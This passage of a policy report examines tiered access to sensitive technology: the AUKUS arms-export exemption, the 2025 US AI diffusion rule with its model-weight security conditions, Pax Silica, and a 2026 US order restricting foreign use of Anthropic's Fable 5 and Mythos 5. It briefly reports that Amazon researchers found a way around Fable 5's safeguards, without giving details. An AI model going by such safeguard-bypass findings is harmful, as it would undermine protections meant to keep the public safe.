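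An ally would find it harder to replace assurance about a foreign AI developer. New Zealand could intercept satellite signals from its own territory, but only the developer and its home government can let an inspector see how the developer stores its model weights. If the United States stopped giving Britain this evidence during an unrelated dispute, Britain could still test any model the developer offered to the public, but those tests would reveal little about whether a spy could copy the weights. To find out, Britain would have to rely on informal contacts or spy on an American company, the kind of conduct Cleveland reportedly said the five countries had avoided.

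## The AUKUS exemption from American arms export licences

The tiers described so far mostly apply to governments and their officials, but an AI developer is usually a private company. One recent American arrangement, part of AUKUS, also admits individually named foreign companies. AUKUS is the partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in September 2021 to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and to develop other advanced military technology together.

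Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), an American company normally needs a licence from the State Department to export any weapon, part, design or service on a list of controlled items. The foreign recipient needs further approval to pass the item on. Since September 1, 2024, many transfers among the three AUKUS countries have been exempt from both requirements.

### How Australia and Britain qualified

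In December 2023 Congress required the president to exempt each of the two allies after certifying that its export controls met an American standard. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026), a country's controls must be "at least comparable" to American law, regulation and policy, and they must cover intangible exports, such as a design sent by e-mail, as well as hardware.

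Comparable export controls matter because an exemption removes the American check on each transfer. If an Australian firm tries to sell an American design to a Chinese buyer, the United States now depends much more on Australian law to stop the sale.

In April 2024 the State Department updated Congress on Australia and Britain but did not certify them (Harris, 2024, *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?*). It certified both in August, after Australia had amended its export law and Britain had issued a general licence for exports to AUKUS partners. The offences that accompanied the Australian act began only in March 2025, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' briefing *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* (2026), so the American finding rested partly on rules that were not yet in force.

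Before AUKUS, treaties with Britain and Australia, in force since 2012 and 2013 respectively, exempted some exports to approved communities of firms. The Australian treaty also came with a list of excluded items. Congress evidently thought the treaties did not go far enough.

### Authorised users and excluded technologies

An Australian or British company can use the exemption only if it is on the State Department's online list of authorised users. To be listed, it must sign a set of terms and conditions and pass a review by its own government. American companies need only register with the department and be eligible for licences. National government departments in all three countries qualify without being listed, but an Australian state government must be on the list.

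Firms have to check the list themselves before each transfer. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), the final version of the exemption, records that one company asked the three governments to announce removals publicly. The department replied that the list was the official record and that users were responsible for checking it.

Some items stay outside the exemption even when both firms are authorised users. The Excluded Technology List covers nearly everything controlled under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among 35 countries to limit the spread of missiles and drones. It also covers nuclear weapons technology, classified equipment for attacking satellites, and classified payloads for undersea drones. Authorised users can still exchange some classified designs without a licence if they follow the usual rules for protecting them.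 Australia and Britain keep their own excluded lists, which don't fully match the American one.

Transfers under the exemption must also normally stay within the territory of the three countries. In December 2025 the State Department added a separate exemption for contractors who support the three countries' forces, so a British firm repairing American-made equipment for British troops overseas may not need a new licence each time.

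### An Australian firm and an American design

Suppose a firm in Adelaide wants to make hatches for armoured vehicles and needs the drawings from a company in Michigan. The drawings are unclassified and on the American control list, but not on the excluded list.

Before the exemption, the Michigan company would normally have applied to the State Department for approval and waited while officials reviewed the recipient and the intended use. It would also have needed an approved agreement before helping the Adelaide firm manufacture the hatch. If the Adelaide firm later wanted a British supplier to make the hinges, it would have needed further American approval to send the drawings to Britain. The 2013 treaty might have spared the two firms some of these steps, but only if they and the project met its conditions.

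Now the Michigan company checks that the Adelaide firm is an authorised user and that the drawings aren't excluded. It also checks the value of the transfer, because the exemption has a ceiling, and whether the hatch counts as "significant military equipment", which firms can't use the exemption to manufacture abroad. These conditions are in the eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation among Australia, the United Kingdom*, the current text of the regulation. If everything is in order, the company sends the drawings with a standard notice about where they may go. (The ceiling exists because Congress must hear about large sales in advance. The defence act for 2026 ended that requirement for exempt transfers, but the regulation still contained the ceiling in June 2026.)

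The exemption applies the third-party rule to goods and companies. The Adelaide firm may pass the drawings to a British supplier that is also an authorised user, but it needs a licence or another exemption to pass them to a local workshop that isn't on the list. It also needs the State Department's authorisation to sell the finished hatches to Japan, even though it made them itself, because the American conditions cover products made from exempt designs.

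If the firm had wanted drawings for a rocket motor, the Michigan company would have needed a licence, because such drawings are on the excluded list. It could have expected a fairly quick answer, as the law sets a limit of 30 days for applications connected with an agreement between governments and 45 days for others.

### Canada, New Zealand and the rest of NATO

Canada has its own, older exemption. American companies can send certain unclassified items without a licence to Canadian government bodies and to companies and people registered in Canada. Recipients need American approval to pass the items on, even within Canada, whereas authorised users in Adelaide and Sydney can exchange exempt drawings without it.

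In April 1999 the State Department removed several kinds of item from Canada's exemption, citing unauthorised exports and re-exports of American equipment. Canada agreed that October to improve its controls, and in 2001 the department widened the exemption significantly. Canada's problem was one of capability, which better rules could fix in about two years, whereas New Zealand lost access over a political dispute and waited decades to recover. The whole of Canada lost access to the removed items because of particular shipments, which gave Ottawa a strong reason to police its companies.

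New Zealand has no equivalent exemption, despite belonging to the Five Eyes, and neither do NATO members outside the Five Eyes. Those NATO members, like Australia and Japan, can use broader authorisations that cover a whole commercial project, but New Zealand cannot. Any government can benefit from a separate exemption for work under a formal armaments agreement with the Pentagon.

The arms export tiers therefore match neither the Five Eyes nor NATO. One company asked the State Department to add Canada to the AUKUS arrangement, and another suggested a general licence for passing items on to NATO and Five Eyes partners. The department declined both, mainly because Congress had written the law for Australia and Britain. Congress probably chose those two countries more because of the submarine project than because it doubted Canada could keep secrets.

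The United States may soon offer a smaller version of the exemption to other partners. On December 3, 2026, Fleet White, an assistant secretary of state, said the department hoped to move ahead within about a month with a general licence for some lower-risk items. He compared the plan with an early stage of the AUKUS exemption. *US hopes to move soon on defense licensing mechanism for partners* (Brunnstrom, 2026) reports that South Korea could benefit. If the plan goes ahead and includes South Korea, the country would enter a tier below Australia's, with its companies able to receive a narrower range of items without a licence.

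### How much the exemption has changed

By the end of 2025, more than 700 Australian and British organisations had become authorised users. The State Department checked three months of licence requests for the two countries against the excluded list. The list ruled out the exemption for about 18 percent of them, and the department had processed those requests in 16.6 days on average.

The other 82 percent were also requests for licences, so they don't show how much trade now moves without one. They apparently came after the exemption began, since the department had expedited them. Most of the applicants were therefore asking for a licence that the excluded list did not require. Some may have dealt with a firm that wasn't yet an authorised user, or exceeded the ceiling on value. Others may have preferred a licence. The department gave no figure for transfers made under the exemption, which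 would be a better measure of its use.

Officials seem to have thought that companies were too cautious. In February 2026 Australian and American officials exchanged letters urging firms to use exemptions "rather than defaulting to licence applications", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS [and GWEO]* (2026). A company has much the same incentive as an analyst who chooses NOFORN. Officials share responsibility for the decision if the company applies for a licence, but the company alone is responsible if it wrongly relies on the exemption. The State Department also weakened the incentive to use the exemption by initially expediting every Australian and British licence application. It now reserves the faster service for exports that can't use an exemption.

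Much of the trade fell outside the exemption. An American official testified in 2023 that the vast majority of defence trade with Australia took place through sales between governments, which follow other rules. The State Department said in January 2026 that it was not changing the process for those sales to Australia or Britain.

### Does the excluded list remove what matters most?

Critics of the excluded list say it denies the exemption to the technology the allies most need to share. In October 2024, two Republican leaders in the House of Representatives urged the White House to share more technology, arguing that the remaining restrictions could hinder competition with China (Robertson (2024), *House leaders urge White House to share more tech with Australia, UK*). Embree and Fein (2026), in *Four Defense Export Reforms for the United States*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation,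 object mainly to the exclusion of missile technology. They argue that the allies are short of munitions and that China, Iran and Russia spread missile technology anyway.

On May 30, 2026, the three AUKUS defence ministers announced their first signature project for advanced technology, a set of payloads for undersea drones, with the first due in service from 2027. Squire Patton Boggs point out that the list of technologies excluded from the exemption includes classified payloads of this kind, so the most sensitive work on the allies' joint project may still need licences.

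The State Department replies that it now issues licences for excluded items quickly, and that officials rather than companies should judge difficult cases. Companies had asked it to exclude missile parts only if they were for use in rockets, which would have left each company to decide whether its part qualified. The department answered that a mistake in a licence application carries less risk than a mistake by a company exporting on its own judgement. An official can still catch an error in an application before the technology goes abroad.

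The second reply is a good argument for reviewing doubtful parts, but a weaker one for reviewing every exchange within a project all three governments have approved. The 18 percent figure counts a request for a missile guidance system the same as one for a minor component, so it doesn't settle the matter either. An average of 16.6 days is short for a single drawing, but could seriously burden engineers who need to exchange designs every week.

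The department had shortened the list before the exemption began, but it rejected the further cuts that companies requested in 2025. It promised to review the list every year for the first five years. In May 2026 the ministers committed to narrowing it, but no amendment had appeared by June 1. In July Embree and Fein were still calling for missile technology to be removed from the list.

### Admitting AI developers in the same order

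The AUKUS exemption covers a state first, then its firms by name, and excludes the most sensitive items. American officials have since based access to AI on company as well as country. The chip rule of January 2025 set conditions for companies, and a list of approved entities followed in June 2026. Those measures govern who may receive a technology, but approving states first and then firms could also work for security assurance.

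Britain and the United States could begin by comparing their security rules for AI developers. If each found the other's rules comparable, it could accept the other government's list of developers that met them, without inspecting every company itself. Australia already does something similar when it reviews an Adelaide firm and puts it forward as fit to hold American designs. Detailed reports on weaknesses in a developer's defences could stay outside the exchange, just as items on the excluded list stay outside the AUKUS exemption.

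However, a finding of comparability requires binding rules on both sides. Governments would also have less need to delegate the checking than the AUKUS countries did, which had to admit hundreds of firms. There are few frontier AI developers, so a foreign government could reasonably ask to examine each one.

Exclusions would also do more harm in an assurance agreement than in the AUKUS exemption. An Australian firm can still get an excluded missile part by applying for a licence, and the American company knows exactly what it is sending. If the United States excluded its most capable unreleased models from an assurance agreement as too sensitive, Britain would receive assurance only about the models whose theft worried it least.

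## The American rule of January 2025 that sorted countries into three groups for AI

Four months after the AUKUS exemption began, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, the United States published a rule that sorted the world's countries for access to AI. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports with both civilian and military uses. It covered the weights of the most capable models and the advanced chips that developers use to train them. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, but the next administration abandoned it two days before that date, so most of it never applied. It is still a rare case of a government publicly ranking countries for AI, and it specified how well a company had to protect model weights.

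### Three groups of countries

The first group had eighteen members besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. The bureau said it chose them because their governments had taken measures to stop advanced technology from being diverted, and because their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served interests they shared with the United States.

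The third group was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo. A briefing by the law firm Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, lists 22 of these countries. They include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also countries that are hardly rivals of the United States, such as Haiti, Somalia and the Central African Republic. All other countries were in the middle group, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

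| Group | Advanced chips for local companies | Controlled weights for local companies |
|---|---|---|
| Eighteen allies and partners | No licence if the buyer made certain promises | No licence if storage was secure |
| Middle group | Licences up to a national limit | Officials would normally refuse |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Officials would normally refuse | Officials would normally refuse |

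The bureau scored each chip by its "total processing performance", roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, then a standard chip for training large models, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800.

Between 2025 and 2027, a middle-group country could import chips with a combined score of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s. Officials would normally approve licences until the country reached that limit and refuse them afterwards. The limit was the same for India as for Malta. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, needed no licence and didn't count towards the limit.

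A government could get its country's limit raised by up to 100 percent by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. As with NATO's Security Assurance form, the assurance came from the state that wanted access. When the rule came out, the list of countries that had given such assurances was empty.

### Why Taiwan ranked above Poland

The first group included all four of America's Five Eyes partners, but otherwise it followed existing alliances less closely. Only 12 of its 18 countries belonged to NATO. Another 19 NATO members, including Poland, Portugal, Greece, Turkey and the three Baltic states, were in the middle group, so Poland had the same chip limit as Vietnam. The middle group also included 17 of the European Union's 27 members.

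The NSA's old list for network operations doesn't explain the ranking either. Of the twenty states in the NSA's Tier B, the rule put ten in the first group and ten in the middle one. It also ranked France above Austria, though the NSA had placed France below it.

A country's place in the AI industry seems to have counted at least as much as its military alliances, though this is partly a guess because the bureau published no assessment of individual countries. Taiwan is the clearest example. The United States doesn't formally recognise it as a state and has no defence treaty with it, but Taiwanese factories make most of the world's most advanced chips. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply machines or memory that the same industry needs, and Ireland, which is neutral, hosts many American companies' data centres.

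### Weights and the company's home country

The rule also introduced the first American export control on model weights. A company needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model (one whose weights are unpublished) if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. The bureau used training computation as a rough measure of a model's capability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

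The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less capable than the best published one, because a thief would have no reason to steal a model when a better one was free to download. Its control on weights also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to American export rules. A French developer that used such chips might therefore have needed American permission to send its own weights to a customer in Poland.

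Whether a company needed a licence depended on both the destination and the company's home country. An American company could store controlled weights in Warsaw without a licence if the data centre met the bureau's security conditions. A Polish company storing them in Warsaw would have needed a licence, which officials would normally have refused. Moving its servers to Berlin wouldn't have removed the need for a licence, because the licence exception excluded any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the first group.

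The Polish company could still have used the model over the internet, because the bureau placed no new restrictions on access to a running model. American officials restricted that access later, in a 2026 order.

### What a company had to prove

A data centre storing model weights abroad had to meet the standard that the American government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year, and the bureau could see the certificate. The rooms with the main servers could not have windows, and the site needed either guards patrolling at all hours or an alarm system with a 15-minute response.

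The company had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used. It also had to vet its staff, rule out anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of a country under an arms embargo, and look for insiders who might steal or misuse the weights.

A further condition dealt with slow theft through the model's own connections. The company had to work out how much data each connection needed to send for its proper purpose, and then cap it at that rate. If somebody could extract the weights through the connection within six months at that rate, the company could offer only a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For example, if the weights fill a file of one terabyte (10¹² bytes), and six months is about 15.8 million seconds, the stricter requirement begins at

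10¹² ÷ 15,800,000 ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

which is far slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

Companies that wanted approval for large numbers of chips also had to show that they had no ties to the military or intelligence services of arms-embargoed countries and did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based there. They had to report their chips' locations twice a year and open their records and sites to the bureau.

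For security assurance, the yearly certificate is probably the most useful part of the rule. An ally could learn from it that a data centre meets a known standard without learning the centre's weak points. But under the rule, the evidence went only to the US government. A developer that kept its weights in California also did not have to meet the storage conditions, because it exported nothing, even though an ally might worry most about theft from those servers.

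### One company's chips

Only companies from the United States and the first group could become "universal validated end users". An American cloud company with this status could build data centres in most of the world without a licence for each one, but it had to keep at least 50 percent of its computing power in the United States. Outside the United States and the first group, it could place no more than 25 percent in total and no more than 7 percent in any one country.

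The company therefore has to keep at least 500,000 chips at home. It can place up to 250,000 in the middle group, but no more than 70,000 in any one country. If it puts 70,000 each in Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates, it can send the remaining 40,000 to other countries in the group, such as Brazil. The other 250,000 can go to allies such as Norway or stay at home. A Norwegian company of the same size would face the 25 and 7 percent limits, but could keep all its chips outside the United States.

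A Polish company could apply only for national status, and had to do so separately for each country where it wanted to build. Its limit in each country rose every quarter, from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 270,000 in late 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. By late 2026 it could have had almost four times as many chips in Poland as the American company in the example. Both companies needed permission to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold there, but only the Polish one needed a licence to store such a model's weights there. The bureau set the limits for national status about 12 months behind the computing capacity it expected the most advanced models to require.

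The Polish company's status also depended on its government. One passage of the rule required an arrangement between the two governments, while another said only that American officials might seek assurances. If either government cancelled an arrangement, the company could lose its status even if it had done nothing wrong.

### The case for the rule and the objections

The bureau argued that every export of advanced AI increases the risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is reliable and the country is an ally. Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. Model weights were a greater danger because a thief could copy them and send them anywhere instantly. The bureau also accepted that American companies needed data centres abroad and that other countries should benefit from AI. The rule would let the technology spread in stages so that officials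 could study the risks of each generation of models before its weights spread worldwide.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, emphasized location. He said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries.

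Chip makers objected at once. Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness and would control technology already found in gaming computers. The American chip industry's trade association complained that the government had rushed the rule out days before a change of president. Nvidia's point about gaming computers was weak, since the bureau had made an exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres. Competitiveness was a more serious concern, because companies in a middle-group country that reached its limit might turn to Chinese suppliers and stay with them. Supporters of the rule replied that Chinese factories could not yet make enough advanced chips even for China, which was a good answer for 2025 but not necessarily for later years.

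Governments in the middle group, including Poland's and Switzerland's, disliked their ranking. The bureau could answer that it was judging safeguards and industry rather than loyalty, and that a government could raise its limit by giving assurances. But without a published assessment, Poland couldn't know which test it had failed, or whether to tighten its export controls or build up its AI industry. The rule also described no procedure for moving into the first group.

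The European Commission said it was concerned that the United States was restricting sales to some member states, and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. The rule also conflicted with the EU's single market, in which goods normally move freely between member states. A German company buying chips without a licence had to promise not to transfer them to a company in Poland without American permission. One argument for the distinction is that EU governments issue most export licences themselves, so Germany's controls may be better than another member's, but the bureau published no evidence that they were.

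### The decision to rescind it

On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and replace it. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, another law firm's briefing, gives as reasons that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. In its announcement, the department objected in particular that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. Officials evidently thought that publishing a ranking did too much harm, though they did not dispute that some countries were riskier than others.

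The department said it would not enforce the rule in the meantime. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*, the department planned a formal notice of rescission but gave neither a date nor the contents of the replacement. The same day, it also issued three guidance documents, listed in Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), on chips used to train AI models, preventing diversion, and China's own advanced chips. The strict controls on chips for China predated the diffusion rule, so they did not end with it.

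### Deals in place of a ranking

The United States has since approved some large chip exports through individual deals. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Both companies had to accept security and reporting conditions, and their governments had promised very large investments in the United States. Money mattered in these deals as well as security, so a middle-group country with less to invest would presumably have found it harder to get the same terms.

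Commercial interests have even improved the position of China, a rival of the United States. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers there, with the American government taking 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 has about the same processing score as the H100. In January 2026 the department began judging applications for such sales individually, whereas under the diffusion rule officials had to presume refusal.

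The American AI Exports Program, based on an executive order of July 2025, promotes exports of complete packages of chips, models, security systems and services. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* dates its launch to October of that year. Groups of companies propose the packages, and the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* says that American officials will present those they select to foreign customers. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* adds that the chosen groups get faster decisions on export licences and priority for federal credit.

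Companies had submitted 78 applications by the end of June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The program chooses among sellers' packages and doesn't rank countries. William Kimmitt, the official in charge of it, said the systems would go to "trusted partners around the world", in an International Trade Administration statement that also stressed American jobs and the use of American technology abroad. Here "trusted" may mean little more than acceptable as a customer, which is much less than it means when the NSA chooses who receives its intercepts.

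Pax Silica is closer to a tier of states. This American-led group aims to secure the supply of what AI depends on, from minerals to chips. Socialist Voice's *Pax Silica* (2026), an article in an Irish political newspaper, names the seven countries that signed its first declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. In June the United States announced further initiatives to expand the group, as Combs reported in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

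In November 2026 the United States, India and eight other countries signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), which places the agreement in the context of competition with China. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026) also lists protecting sensitive technologies among the declaration's aims. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration creates five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

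Pax Silica's membership depends more on what a country can supply or pay for, and on its willingness to side with the United States in this competition, than on how well it keeps secrets. Israel, Singapore, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were all in the middle group of the diffusion rule, and the NSA's old list put Israel and India at its limited-cooperation level. Members could still use the working groups to agree on a common standard for protecting weights. Exchanging test reports on developers' defences would be harder in a group chosen mainly for its chips, minerals and money.

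## The American order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The diffusion rule controlled chips and model weights but left people free to use a running model over the internet. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted that too, for two models from one company. On June 12 it told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that no foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a government licence. The requirement was the same for citizens of allies such as Britain as for citizens of rivals such as Russia. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, having already let more than a hundred American organisations regain access.

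The department doesn't appear to have published any of its three letters to Anthropic. Their wording became public through journalists, lawyers and the company's own statements.

### Who had access before the order

Mythos models are unusually good at finding flaws in software, which helps both people who want to repair the flaws and people who want to break in. Anthropic therefore kept the first version, Mythos Preview, from the public. In April 2026 it gave the model to roughly 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

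Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that evaluates advanced models, had already tested Mythos by then. Germany's cybersecurity agency had talked to Anthropic about how the model worked but could not test it, The Decoder reported. This fits the old tiers of trust, which put Five Eyes members ahead of other NATO allies, though Britain also had an institute set up for such testing.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), the company looked for organisations whose software, if attacked, could cause a catastrophe. It estimated that for most of them, more than 100 million people would be at risk. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

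A Financial Times report, quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, lists fourteen of the countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. All but India and Switzerland had been in the top group of the diffusion rule. The overlap may not be a coincidence, because Anthropic had worked with the American government before the expansion.

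The new members included NATO, the South Korean company Samsung and Australia's signals intelligence agency, according to Security Affairs' *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*. Until then, only the American and British governments had access. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1 that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, would be the first EU body to get the model.

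Anthropic released the next version on June 9 in two forms. Fable 5, which has strong safeguards against misuse, went to the public. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

### The order of June 12

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's briefing *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which drew on a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg.

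The order also covered foreigners inside the United States. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". A Canadian programmer in San Francisco therefore lost access, as did a bank in Toronto. Anthropic's own foreign employees also lost access, though the company presumably needed some of them to fix the problem that worried the government.

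Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Checking passports at login would not have been enough, because companies' internal tools may automatically send foreign employees' requests to a controlled model, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns.

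Anthropic may be better prepared for a future order. HSF Kramer (2026), another law firm, noted that the company had since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. With that data, it could in principle give Canadians access while excluding others, which it could not do in June.

### Two legal grounds

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment bound for China, according to Just Security. It can send them without consulting the public, so it was able to act within hours.

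Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert quoted in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the department had never used this power before. The other ground is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

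Neither ground obviously covers someone in Ottawa typing questions into a model. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it had none. In effect, the order treated something close to disclosure as strictly as a release.

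The order's scope was also odd, because the second ground concerns a short list of countries but the order covered foreigners from every country. Officials could reply that a Chinese agency might use the models through an account in Toronto, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the worry about military intelligence some factual basis. But its briefing finds no precedent for using the second ground to cover every foreigner regardless of country or purpose.

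On June 18 four members of Congress from both parties asked the department to explain the order. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked whether officials had carried out the consultation that the 2018 act requires before they control an emerging technology, and whether other public models had the same capability. An American legal technology company with staff in Canada sued to have the order struck down, but the department lifted the controls a week later.

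### Why the government acted and how Anthropic replied

The order came after Amazon researchers reported finding a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Administration officials also complained that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

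Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that the US issued the order because a group linked to China had accessed the model. If the report about the South Korean company is right, it is a problem for any scheme that ranks only countries, because officials apparently distrusted a company from an American treaty ally.

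Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the reported weakness narrow and said other public models could do the same things. It argued that no developer can yet make safeguards perfect, and that the government's standard would therefore stop nearly every new release. The company did not object to the government's power to block unsafe models, but it wanted a process set out in law, with clear technical grounds. It said it had so far received only verbal evidence.

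More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic says government testers later agreed that Fable 5's safeguards had been extremely strong even before the company improved them. That makes the order look excessive, although the testers assessed the safeguards, not whether a Chinese-linked organisation had access to Mythos.

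Politics may have influenced the order. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But Bloomberg Law's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump said on June 19 that he did not see the company as a security threat, and that he praised its response. The government also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, to begin releasing its GPT-5.6 models with a small group of approved partners. So officials were worried about more than one company, even if the dispute made them quicker to act against Anthropic.

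### Allies ask for an exception

Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada and others would be at fault if they failed to diversify, according to Bloomberg Law's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

Britain spent the weekend lobbying for an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. This was only one anonymous source, but Britain did not get an exemption. The article also reports that insiders thought Trump would sooner drop the restriction for everyone than exempt one country, which is roughly what happened.

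In the House of Lords on June 16, a minister stressed that Britain's institute had tested both models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The minister said Britain was in touch with the American government but would not discuss that government's export decisions, and pointed to £1.6 billion of planned spending on British AI companies and hardware. One peer defended the Americans, saying that they had acted urgently on a security flaw and that American companies had lost access too.

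The EU had more reason to feel singled out, since Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos only days earlier, after weeks of negotiation. Even so, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was conciliatory at the G7 summit in France from June 15 to 17. She praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly and argued that European use of the best models was in both sides' interest. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, was blunter, telling Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset".

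The G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models. President Emmanuel Macron of France pushed for it, and Lutnick took part in the talks. The partners could be countries or companies, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). If they were countries, access would have followed existing alliances, but if they were companies, a French bank could have gained access before the French government. No agreement appears to have followed.

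### A list of American organisations

On June 26 Lutnick wrote again, this time to Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Semafor counted more than 100 institutions on the list, including large companies and government agencies. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a commentary from the British foreign affairs institute Chatham House, points out that all of them were American.

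The department now sorted users by organisation instead of nationality. A French engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos 5, but a British government analyst in London could not. Intelligence agencies would find this strange, because they assume that a foreign officer answers to a foreign government. The department seems to have assumed that an employee answers mainly to the employer. That is usually true of software engineers, and a user's employer is much easier to check than every user's nationality.

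The arrangement resembles the AUKUS exemption, which also admits organisations by name, but the AUKUS countries first approved one another's export controls. No such approval preceded this arrangement, and the list included no foreign organisations. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
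|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | More than 100 American organisations, including their foreign staff |
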